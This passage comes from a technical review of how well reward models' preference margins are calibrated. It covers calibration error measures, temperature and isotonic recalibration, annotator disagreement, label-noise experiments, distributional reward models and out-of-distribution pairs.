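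The ECE also depends on the width of the bins. Suppose a model gives half of its pairs 70% and the other half 90%, and is right on 80% of each half. With separate bins the ECE is 10%, but in a single wide bin the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE because each holds few pairs. If a bin holds only 25 pairs and the model is perfectly calibrated at 80%, the observed share will still miss by about 6 points on average, by chance. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which covers reward learning for simulated control tasks, uses 10 bins over the range from 0 to 1. Its preferred item always comes second in the pair, so its calibration plots cover only half of that range, or five bins.

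The difficulty of the pairs often matters more than any of this. ECE is at least as large as the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy. A Skywork model scored 93.1% on RewardBench and 49.3% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. If its average confidence were 90% on both, its ECE would be at least 3.1% on the first and 40.7% on the second. The source of the labels matters too. Malik and colleagues checked most of their right and wrong responses with verifiers, by majority vote or by hand, whereas Bai and colleagues used the choices of single crowdworkers. A reward model calibrated to noisy human choices will look underconfident on carefully checked ones.

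*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows how these problems combine. It trains a model to predict a probability for each quality rating a response could receive, groups the ratings into bad, normal and good, and tests those probabilities against labels checked by people and a language model.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B, the baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
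| Ordinal model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| Ordinal model with an extra training method | 90.9% | 5.2% |

These figures describe quality grades, so they aren't comparable with the 2.76% that Peng and colleagues report for pairs after fitting a curve. The paper credits the extra training method with preventing overconfidence. But accuracy and ECE add up to about 96% for both the baseline and the best model. If both columns describe the same predictions and the models are overconfident at every confidence level, this sum is the average stated confidence. The best model would then be about as confident as the baseline but right more often.

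Some papers add other measures, such as the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which calibrates reward models for mathematical reasoning, notes that binned measures such as ECE can reward a model that always returns the average. The Brier score penalises this. In the example of 100 pairs, the constant answer of 71% has a Brier score of 0.206 (lower is better) and a fully recalibrated model has 0.198. The original overconfident margins have 0.214, worse than the constant answer even though they contain more information.

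### Repairing the scale

A lower ECE doesn't always mean a better reward model. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback before training. ECE fell from 18.3% to 8.6%, while the reward models kept 93 to 95% of their original accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels caps the ideal margin at 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 70%, so the flips shrank margins that were too wide and pulled the predicted probabilities towards 50%.

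Temperature scaling shrinks them without spoiling any labels. It divides every margin by the same positive number T, the temperature, before applying the logistic function:

p = σ(Δ / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident, and one below 1 makes it more confident. The analyst chooses the T that minimizes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on labelled pairs that the reward model didn't train on. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits one temperature per reward model in this way on 11,026 pairs and tests it on 11,535 others, with no prompts in common.

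Suppose a reward model scores 400 held-out pairs, 100 at each of four margins. The second column below gives the number of pairs on which it favoured the right response. The other columns give the probability under the plain formula and after each kind of recalibration.

| Margin | Right out of 100 | Plain formula | Temperature, T = 3 | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58 | 62% | 54% | 58% |
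| 1.5 | 70 | 82% | 62% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 67 | 95% | 73% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 85 | 99% | 84% | 85% |

The plain formula is overconfident at every margin, with an ECE of 14.6%. Its average loss is 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. A temperature of about 3 minimizes the loss, reducing it to 0.59 and the ECE to 4.6%. The remaining error comes from the shape of the curve, because a single temperature can't raise the probability at a margin of 1.5 and also lower it at a margin of 3.

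Peng and colleagues used a related method, Platt scaling, which fits σ(aΔ + b). The factor a corresponds to 1/T, and b shifts the curve. For pairs, it makes sense to leave b out, because two responses with equal scores should each have a 50% probability of being better, and this holds only when b = 0.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls as the margin rises. The analyst sorts the pairs by margin and starts with the observed share of correct pairs at each margin. In the example, the share drops from 70% at a margin of 1.5 to 67% at a margin of 3, so the method merges these two groups and assigns both their average, 68.5%. If that average had been below the previous group's 58%, the method would have merged that group too, and so on until no drops remained.

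The isotonic ECE is zero on these 400 pairs because the method copies the observed shares. With 100 pairs per margin, chance alone easily moves a share by 4 or 5 points, so the ECE on new pairs would be above zero. Temperature scaling fits a single number, so it needs far fewer labels to be reliable. Isotonic regression is worth the extra labels when the true curve isn't logistic.

Neither method changes which response the model favours or reverses the order of two pairs, though isotonic regression can create ties, as it does here. The 15 wrong predictions at a margin of 5 still rank above every pair with a smaller margin. Discrimination, measured as in the first section, stays at 0.62 after either method. A developer who keeps only the top quarter of pairs will keep the same ones, 15% of them wrong. Recalibration helps by raising the estimated error rate for those pairs to 15%, from less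 than 1% under the plain formula.

### Where one fitted map fails

As in the cubed-scores example, a single map can be right on average but wrong for each type of prompt. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of safety prompts and 60% of maths prompts at a margin of 2. If the held-out data contain equal numbers of each at that margin, recalibration will map a margin of 2 to a 75% probability of being right. If users then ask only maths questions, the recalibrated model will be overconfident by 15 points at that margin.

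On RewardBench 2, the leading Skywork model picked the right response on 98.4% of Focus prompts but 66.3% of Precise Instruction Following prompts. The relation between score and quality can also differ between prompts within one dataset. *InfAlign* (2024) took 10 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, scored 100 responses to each with a reward model trained on that data, and compared each response's score with its rank among the hundred. On most prompts the scores deviated clearly from the ranks, by amounts that varied between prompts. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration, but log-odds don't have to line up with ranks, so it doesn't prove that the margins were wrong. It does mean that the same margin can separate distant ranks on one prompt and neighbouring ranks on another.

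A natural fix is to fit a separate map for each type of prompt. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) does something similar for decision models, which answer short questions with probabilities and don't score pairs of responses. It fits one temperature each for multiple-choice, yes-or-no and rating questions. It also raises any temperature below 1 to 1, so that recalibration never makes a model more confident. The paper's own measure of capability rose by 6.7 points for one overconfident Gemma model and by 10 points for a smaller one. But each extra map needs its own labelled data, and somebody has to know in advance which divisions between prompts matter.

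Training the policy also changes the kinds of response pairs that have a given margin, even though people's preference between two given responses doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. Early in training, a margin of 2 might usually separate a correct answer from an incorrect one. Later, when most answers are correct, the same margin might more often come from a difference in length or tone. A temperature fitted on the early pairs would then be wrong for the later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook on fast decision models that covers reward models, lists calibration under changing data as an open challenge.

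The effect is easier to measure in process reward models, which score the steps of a solution, because their scores are meant to be probabilities. A score of 0.75 after the third step means the policy has a 75% chance of reaching the right answer from there. To make the training labels, developers let a policy finish the solution several times from a given step and record the share of successes, such as 12 out of 16.

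These probabilities depend on the policy by definition. If a strong policy finishes a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 50% of the time, a process reward model that predicts the strong policy's chances perfectly will overestimate the weak one's by 30 percentage points. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this error from the model's own mistakes. They trained a process reward model on maths problems with images. On new problems from a dataset used in training, its errors were centred on zero. On a held-out geometry dataset, its errors were much larger, even with the same policy. When they switched to a weaker policy, the model overestimated the chance of success on both kinds of problem, especially the held-out ones.

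Developers can correct a process reward model fairly easily in such cases by letting the new policy finish more solutions and checking the answers automatically. To recalibrate a Bradley-Terry model for a new policy, they need people to compare the new responses. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly for about five weeks, collecting 22,000 comparisons of responses from updated policies.

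## Can a margin tell a clear preference from a disputed or mislabelled one?

A preference label can be right in three senses. It can match the choice of another randomly chosen annotator, the choice of most annotators, or a checkable fact. If 60% of people prefer response A because it reads better, but only B answers the question correctly, a label favouring A matches the majority and has a 60% chance of matching a random annotator, but it is factually wrong.

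| Standard | Chance that A is "right" | Ideal margin for A |
|---|---|---|
| One more annotator | 60% | 0.41 |
| A majority vote of five | 68% | 0.77 |
| The majority of everybody | 100% | unlimited |
| The correct answer | 0% | unlimited, in favour of B |

A margin calibrated to one row is wrong for the others. Whether a label counts as "mislabelled" also depends on the standard. A label that favours B is an ordinary minority opinion by the first standard, a mistake by the majority standard, and correct by the factual standard.

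### Disputed pairs

Most public preference datasets contain one label per pair, which hides any disagreement between annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual annotations behind two of them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. A pair counts as "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they all saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

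The team then read samples of these pairs to find out why people disagreed. The most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and the other 53. People also disagreed over formatting, refusals, or the meaning of an ambiguous prompt. Factual errors and other faults in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24% of the samples, respectively. So most of these disagreements are differences in taste or interpretation rather than labelling mistakes.

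To measure margins on such pairs, the team trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on all the individual annotators' labels. The table shows the average probability that the logistic formula assigned to the response the model scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
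|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the models were as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones, and slightly more confident where annotators held strong opposing preferences. On HelpSteer2, they were only 2 to 4 points less confident about diverging pairs. They were 8 to 12 points less confident about ties. The margin therefore carries some information about whether two responses are equally good, but almost none about whether people disagree about which is better.

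Training on all the labels lowered confidence on every kind of pair but did not separate the disputed pairs from the rest. It made the MultiPref model much better calibrated on average. The model's predicted probability averaged 64.7%, and its predictions matched individual annotators' labels 64.8% of the time. The model trained on majority labels had an average predicted probability of 76.2% but matched individual annotators' labels only 66.3% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 10 points. A margin can therefore be well calibrated on average and still be useless for finding disputed pairs.

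Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small margin identifies a disputed pair. They report the discrimination measure from the first section, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their own Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets. Two much larger public reward models, from Skywork and Nvidia, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Any undisputed pairs that annotators agreed were ties would lower these figures somewhat, because a tie should also have a small margin.

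Even an ideal margin would score well below 1 on this test, because four annotators are a small sample. If 80% of people prefer a response, four random annotators will still disagree 59% of the time. Suppose half the pairs split people 80 to 20 and the other half split them evenly. Margins that matched the exact split for every pair would score only 0.68 at predicting which pairs show a disagreement. A score of 0.65 is therefore respectable, but 0.44 is still poor.

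The failure probably occurs because people disagree about features that a reward model detects easily, such as length and formatting. If most annotators prefer longer answers, the model learns to reward length, and a 356-word answer beats a 53-word one by a wide margin. An LLM judge did little better in the same study. On MultiPref it declared a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

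### Labels swapped on purpose

It's hard to tell which naturally occurring labels are mistakes, so Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, introduced mistakes deliberately. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Wu then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each version for a single pass, starting from the language models DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and used every reward model to score the same 8,552 test pairs, with their original labels unchanged.

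The average margin in favour of the chosen response shrank steadily as more labels were swapped. According to a curve fitted to the results, it halved at 16.3% swaps for DeBERTa and at 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed little at first. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 points at 10% swaps, 2.5 at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the labels no longer contain any information.

Label noise caps ideal margins, and that cap predicts roughly this pattern. If a share s of labels flips at random, small ideal margins shrink in proportion to 1 − 2s, so they halve at 25% flips, and larger ones halve sooner. The order of the two responses doesn't change until s reaches 50%. DeBERTa's halving point fits this prediction. Gemma's is too high, which suggests that something other than the labels, perhaps the short training, was already limiting its margins. HH-RLHF also contained plenty of noise before Wu added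 any. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs.

Individual judgements changed more than overall accuracy did. At 10% swaps, DeBERTa favoured a different response than the unswapped model did on 11.3% of test pairs. Given the 0.9-point fall in accuracy, this implies that about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably have followed any change to the training data.

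When half the labels were randomly swapped, the share of test pairs that DeBERTa got right with a wide margin fell from 39% to almost nothing, while the share it got wrong with a wide margin didn't rise. This is reassuring about random errors, but the mistakes of annotators who share a bias don't cancel, because they all push the margin in the same direction.

Wu also swapped 30% of labels, either on the pairs with the widest margins (easy pairs) or on those with the narrowest (hard pairs). Swapping the hard pairs nearly eliminated the average margin for both architectures, while swapping the easy ones left it largely intact. DeBERTa's preferences changed on 40% of test pairs after the hard swaps and on 23% after the easy ones. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns mostly from hard pairs.

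That result is surprising. If people split 52 to 48 on a pair, swapping its label should teach the model very little that is false, whereas swapping the label on a pair where nearly everyone agrees should teach it the reverse of a strong pattern. The Bradley-Terry loss also penalises those swapped high-agreement pairs most heavily. The result may depend on how the experiment ranked pairs as easy or hard, and it needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

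Finally, Wu tested how the swaps affect best-of-N sampling. For each of 200 prompts, a separate language model generated 64 responses, and a reward model trained on swapped labels selected the one it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded that response. With no swaps, picking the best of 64 raised the grade by 0.335. With 50% swaps, it was essentially no better than picking at random. Every reward model's own top score still rose with N, even with 50% swaps, because adding responses can raise the maximum but never lower it. The grader was trained on the same dataset, so its grades measure how much of the original signal survived rather than how much people would have liked the responses.

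### From the average to a single pair

In Wu's experiment, the average margin is a far more sensitive sign of noisy training labels than accuracy is, because averaging over thousands of pairs removes most of the variation between them. With 10% of the labels swapped, the average fall in DeBERTa's margins was 0.36 times the standard deviation of the changes on individual pairs. Over 8,552 pairs, that is more than 30 standard errors, far too much to be chance. The fall is almost undetectable on a single pair, though. If the changes are roughly normally distributed, the margin fell on about 64% of pairs and rose on the other 36%.

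The average margin is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Wu could compare it with that of a model trained on the original labels, but a developer with only one reward model can't tell whether its margins are small because of noisy labels, close pairs or early stopping.

Finding a particular mislabelled pair is a different problem, and one can work out how much a margin could help. Suppose somebody has swapped 10% of labels at random, and a reward model that hasn't trained on these pairs is perfectly calibrated to the labels as they were before. It gives response A a probability p, but the label names B. Either the annotator chose A and the swap reversed it, or the annotator really did choose B. The chance of a swap is

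0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p))

| Model's probability for A | Chance that a label for B was swapped |
|---|---|
| 60% | 14% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 98% | 84% |

When the margin implies a 70% preference, four out of five labels that contradict it are honest minority choices. A swapped label is the more likely explanation only when the margin is very wide, and this calculation assumes that wide margins are calibrated. Wu's unswapped DeBERTa model agreed with only about two thirds of the HH-RLHF test labels, so a calibrated model would seldom produce margins that wide on this dataset. Methods like RLTHF, from the first section, risk treating honest choices as errors because they flip labels that strongly contradict the margin without asking anyone. This may work well where most pairs have a clear winner, but where people disagree, it would remove the minority's votes and make the next reward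 model overconfident.

Asking annotators to confirm their choices might not catch many errors either. In another part of the study, Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot responses. On four trials each, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, said they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They objected in only 9% of the 200 trials, but in about a third of the trials their written justification described the response they had originally chosen. The page showed only one response, so asking annotators to compare both again might work better.

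### Predicting a spread of rewards

A single score can't distinguish a response that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of people love and the other half hate. Several teams have therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response.

The simplest version predicts a mean and a variance. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the difference between two responses' rewards follows a normal distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and more than 1.5 as a strong preference. Two pairs can both have an average difference of zero but different standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will call a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie, 17% will slightly prefer each response, and 23% will strongly prefer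 each. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs a margin of zero.

The team trained this model to match the whole spread of annotators' answers to each pair. For HelpSteer2, it also trained a classifier to predict how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treated a response as divisive if scores of 1 and 5 were both likely.

| Model | Finding disputes, MultiPref | Finding disputes, HelpSteer2 |
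|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, trained on the spread of answers | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Classifier over scores from 1 to 5 | not applicable | 0.65 |

Both models trained on the spread of answers ranked responses about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models did. They were only modestly good at finding disputes, partly because each pair had few annotators. The classifier was still good enough to be useful on the WildBench benchmark. The team read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive and found that 21 had one response that complied and one that refused, and 8 were ambiguous.

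In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) also train a model to predict means and variances, but they use numerical ratings of separate attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. They compared two training methods. The first draws a random score from the predicted distribution and penalises its squared distance from the rating. On average, this penalty equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance, so shrinking the variance always lowers it. In practice, the spread fell to about 0.01 and no longer described people's preferences. The second method, maximum likelihood, fits the mean and variance that make the observed ratings most probable. If similar responses were rated 1, 3 and 5, the best fit has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.7, and if all three were rated 3, the best variance is zero.

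The version whose variance collapsed ranked better, scoring 92.9 on RewardBench against 91.7 for the maximum likelihood version. A developer choosing between them by benchmark accuracy would pick the one with the less meaningful variance.

Even a variance fitted by maximum likelihood doesn't necessarily measure disagreement between people. The standard release of HelpSteer2 combines its annotators' ratings into one number per attribute. A model trained on those numbers can learn how far they differ from its predictions, but not how much the annotators disagreed with each other. Part of the variance may reflect differences in quality that the model can't detect.

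A normal distribution also has only one peak. If half of annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, the fitted normal distribution peaks at 3, a rating that nobody gave. Quantile regression avoids this by predicting several cut-off points, or quantiles, such as the ratings that 10% and 90% of annotators fall below. For the divided response, the lower quantiles would be 1 and the upper ones 5. To learn the 90% point, the model is penalised nine times as heavily for a guess that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, so the penalty is lowest when 90% of ratings lie below the guess. Lou and colleagues describe a reward model by Nicolai Dorka trained in this way on attribute scores.

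*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also allows a response's score distribution to have several peaks. Its model uses a language model's next-word probabilities to assign each response a probability for every digit from 1 to 9. The probability that A beats B is the total probability of all digit pairs in which A's is higher. The paper argues that this lets the model represent disagreement between annotators. The calibration results in the previous section don't test that claim, because they compare predictions with agreed quality grades. They also don't compare the model with a Bradley-Terry model.

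### Can binary labels reveal a variance?

Ratings contain information about spread, but a binary preference label only records which response won. Several of these methods are meant to learn a distribution from binary labels alone.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give every response a normal distribution of rewards with its own mean and variance. The probability that A beats B is the average of σ(z), where z follows a normal distribution whose mean is the difference between the two means and whose variance is the sum of the two variances. Very different distributions can then predict the same thing:

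| Difference between means | Standard deviation of z | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 2 | 73% |
| 2.7 | 4 | 73% |

Independent binary labels on this pair cannot distinguish these rows, however many are collected, because more labels only make the estimate of the 73% more precise and give no information about the variance.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues explain why training still produces some variance. Lowering the variance makes a label more probable when the mean difference favours the chosen response, and raising it does the same when the mean difference favours the rejected one. They interpret this as the model becoming more certain when it is right and less certain when it is wrong. But if 73% of labels on similar pairs favour A and the model already predicts 73%, the pressures to raise and lower the variance cancel exactly, whatever its current value.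 Otherwise, the variance responds to how well the model fits its training labels. A model flexible enough to get every training pair right would shrink all its variances, including those on pairs that divide people evenly.

Digit probabilities have the same problem. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70% of the time. Everyone might rate B a 5, while 70% of people rate A a 9 and 30% rate it a 1. Or everyone might rate A a 5, while 70% rate B a 1 and 30% rate it a 9. The binary labels are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which response is divisive.

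More comparisons can help if they involve the same response. A divisive response should beat strong rivals and lose to weak ones unusually often, so a well-connected set of comparisons could reveal its variance, provided the variance is a property of the response and the assumed distribution is right. But in typical preference data, each response appears in only one comparison, so the estimated variance depends heavily on how the model generalizes from similar responses.

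The test that Sun, Cheng and colleagues ran doesn't show whether their model learned anything useful about variance. They reversed different shares of the training labels and measured the model's average uncertainty on whole datasets. Uncertainty rose until about half the labels were reversed and then fell, as it should. But they defined uncertainty as the overlap between reward distributions, which depends on the means as well as the variances. If every variance were fixed at 1, the overlap of two responses would be e^(−Δ²/8), where Δ is the difference between their means. Shrinking Δ from 2 to 0.5 would raise the overlap from 0.61 to 0.97. In Wu's experiment, ordinary margins shrank as the share of swapped labels approached 50%, so a model that had learned nothing about variance could have produced the same curve. Sun, Cheng and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of ensemble,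 but not with the margins of a single reward model.

Their benchmark results support the same conclusion. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, the model was right 50.2% of the time, no better than guessing. If its variances had reflected this, its probabilities would have been near 50% and its average loss near 0.69. The loss was 1.02, only slightly lower than a standard Bradley-Terry model's 1.04.

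The results from Zhang and colleagues also fit this account. Of their two mean-and-variance models, the one trained only on which response won was worse at finding disputes and much less accurate, agreeing with 53% of MultiPref labels against 66% for the other. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the models differed in more than their labels. One of them also allowed for annotators judging similar responses alike.

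### Matching the split with several reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train an ensemble of reward models instead of using one to represent everybody. Each member's vote has a fixed weight and goes to the response it scores higher, regardless of the size of the margin. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the weighted share of members that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. Disagreement between members is meant to reproduce disagreement between people, whereas most ensembles use it to measure epistemic uncertainty.

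With weights of 50, 30 and 20%, for instance, the ensemble can match a 70–30 split if the first and third members rank A above B and the second ranks B above A. It can also represent preferences that no single set of scores can. In the second section's example of cyclic preferences, the best Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for every pair, but three equally weighted members, one for each ranking, reproduce the true two-thirds majorities exactly.

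Halpern and colleagues prove that a small ensemble is enough in principle. The number of members needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared gap between the ensemble's shares and the true ones. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with all the true shares known, so they build an approximation one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the share of annotators who chose each response. They train each new member on the gap between those shares and the ensemble's current vote, and adjust all the weights.

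They trained ensembles of up to eight members on four datasets with several judgements per pair, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In one of the four, the judgements came from models rather than people. Two to four members were enough to match the observed shares better than any single reward model with an all-or-nothing vote, and the gains tapered off at around six.

An all-or-nothing vote for the majority is an easy baseline to beat. On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, it has a squared error of 0.09. Always predicting 50% has an error of only 0.04 on that pair, and it beats the vote whenever the majority is smaller than 75%. In MultiPref, the average majority was 63%. A single Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 70% preference through its margin. A comparison with such a model, trained on the same shares and properly recalibrated, would show whether the ensemble predicts disagreement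 better than a margin does.

The method also can't identify which groups of people hold which views. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if people held all six possible rankings equally often. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of people in the second. An ensemble can therefore be perfectly calibrated on pairs and still give a wrong estimate of how many people would like a given response best.

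Like the models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the spread of answers, these ensembles need several annotations per pair, and a handful gives only a rough estimate of the split. If 70% of people prefer A, the share among four annotators can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This sampling error adds an average of 0.05 to the squared error on that pair, even if the ensemble predicts exactly 70%. That is more than the 0.04 a model would add by predicting 50% instead. The extra error from sampling is the same for every model tested on the same labels, so with enough pairs a developer can still find out which model is better calibrated, but not how close it is to perfect.

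## What happens to margins on unfamiliar prompts and responses?

A reward model trained on English chat may later score legal advice, French poetry or a new style of answer. Its margins on that text look like any others, even if nothing in its training supports them. How misleading they are seems to depend more on whether the features that predicted good responses in training still do so than on how unfamiliar the text is.

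### Why training leaves distant margins unchecked

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the margins a reward model gives the training pairs. Two reward models that give those pairs the same margins therefore have the same loss, however much their margins differ on other pairs.

A linear head makes the problem easy to see, because its margin is simply

Δ = w · (z₁ − z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two responses' features and w is the list of learned weights. Doubling the difference between the features doubles the margin, whether or not any training pair differed by that much.

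Suppose a reward model has only two features, length and legal citations. In 10,000 training pairs, the responses differ by one unit of length, and the longer response wins 75% of the time. In four other pairs, the responses differ by one unit of legal citations, and the response with more citations wins three times. The model then scores new pairs that differ by four units.

| | Length | Legal citations |
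|---|---|---|
| Training pairs that differ in this feature | 10,000 | 4 |
| Learned weight | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Margin on a new pair | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Probability from the logistic formula | 99% | 99% |
| Standard error of that margin | 0.09 | 4.6 |

The two margins are identical, but the second could easily have the wrong sign. Averaging the probability over the plausible weights would give about 81% for the citations pair instead of 99%. If the difference kept growing, this average would level off at about 83%, while the probability from the logistic formula would approach 100%.

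The standard errors come from the method that *RewardUQ* calls a Bayesian linear head. For a pair whose features differ by d, the variance of the margin is dᵀH⁻¹d. H is the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all training pairs, each weighted by p(1 − p), plus a small constant on the diagonal, which the example leaves out. The variance is therefore large in directions where few training pairs differed. The margin doesn't contain this information, so some distance-aware models compute it separately.

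Even the small standard error for length may be too low, because it assumes that the effect of length is linear. No training pair differed by more than one unit in length. If readers prefer longer answers only up to a point, the margin of 4.4 is wrong no matter how many pairs the model was trained on.

In real reward models, a neural network computes the features and usually normalises them, which keeps margins from growing without limit. The network also determines how far apart the features of unfamiliar texts are. We therefore need experiments to find out how margins behave in practice.

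### Translated and scrambled summaries

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of a single reward model, a version of DeBERTa released by the OpenAssistant project. The model's training data included human comparisons of English summaries. LeVine's team tested it on such comparisons, where the prompt is the text to summarise and the responses are two summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and kept the original labels. The table shows averages across the three languages.

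| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

The model was badly calibrated even on familiar text. Translating the summaries made this worse, while translating only the prompts reduced the ECE.

If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 87% on the English text, 81% with translated prompts and 86% with translated summaries. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy but lowered confidence more, so calibration improved. Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by almost seven points and confidence by only about one.

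Some of the lost accuracy may come from the translations rather than the reward model. People chose between the English summaries, and machine translation can add mistakes to the one they preferred or smooth over the clumsy wording that made the other one worse.

LeVine and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words in the English text. At a 25% rate, part of one prompt became "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Light scrambling of the summaries lowered accuracy while confidence stayed high, so the model became overconfident. With heavier scrambling, confidence also fell to match accuracy, and calibration on the most scrambled summaries was better than on the original ones. Translated summaries behaved like lightly scrambled ones, with about 15% of words changed.

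Scrambling the prompts had much less effect. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the team expected, which suggests that the model scored the summaries largely without using the source text.

The good calibration on heavily scrambled summaries is weak evidence that margins are trustworthy, because a model can be calibrated there by answering 50% every time. LeVine and colleagues also warn that the original labels may no longer hold for such text. If both summaries are unintelligible, neither is better, and 50% is the correct answer. The uncertainty is then aleatoric, so the low confidence doesn't show that the model can detect gaps in what it has learned. A better test would use unfamiliar pairs in which one summary is still clearly better.

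The linear-head argument predicts wide margins far from the training data, but here the margins shrank. This result doesn't contradict the argument, because a margin depends only on the difference between two responses. Scrambling both summaries probably changes many of their features in the same way, and those shared changes cancel in the subtraction. The argument is most concerning when the two responses differ in a way that the training pairs seldom did, such as when only one contains legal citations. LeVine and colleagues didn't test that case, because they always translated or scrambled both summaries.

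### Detecting unfamiliar text from the scores

The same study tried to detect shifted pairs with the energy score, a measure borrowed from image classification. For two responses with scores s₁ and s₂ it is

E = −log(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

High energy is meant to indicate unfamiliar text. This makes sense for a classifier, because each output rises as the input looks more like the training examples of one class. An input that doesn't resemble the examples of any class therefore gets low outputs and high energy.

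The reasoning transfers poorly to reward models, whose scores are supposed to rise with quality. Scores of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.1, while scores of −2 and −4 give 1.9, although the margin is 2 in both cases. The second pair's higher energy could mean that the answers are unfamiliar, or that they are familiar but bad. Bradley-Terry training also leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by an arbitrary constant, which changes the energy.

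The detection rates were modest. A shifted pair had a higher energy than a familiar one 73% of the time with translated summaries, 63% with translated prompts and 77% with both, compared with 50% for guessing. If the study's other measure follows the usual convention, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs would also accept about 71% of pairs with translated summaries, though ordinary language-identification software would detect nearly all of them.

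On scrambled text, the energy score still did better than the confidence computed from the margin, so a small margin is an even less reliable sign that a pair is unfamiliar.

### Connectivity between training and test data

Sometimes a developer can compare the new pairs with the training pairs directly. Pukdee and colleagues, whose theorem about the Bradley-Terry loss appeared in the second section, propose a measure called connectivity for this. Take any two reward models of a given type. Find the average squared difference between their margins on the training pairs, and divide it by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take over all such pairs of models:

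λ = min over f, g of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / E_test[(Δf − Δg)²]

If λ is close to zero, two models can agree almost perfectly on the training data but disagree widely on the test data, so the training data gives little reason to prefer one to the other. If the training and test pairs come from the same distribution, λ is 1.

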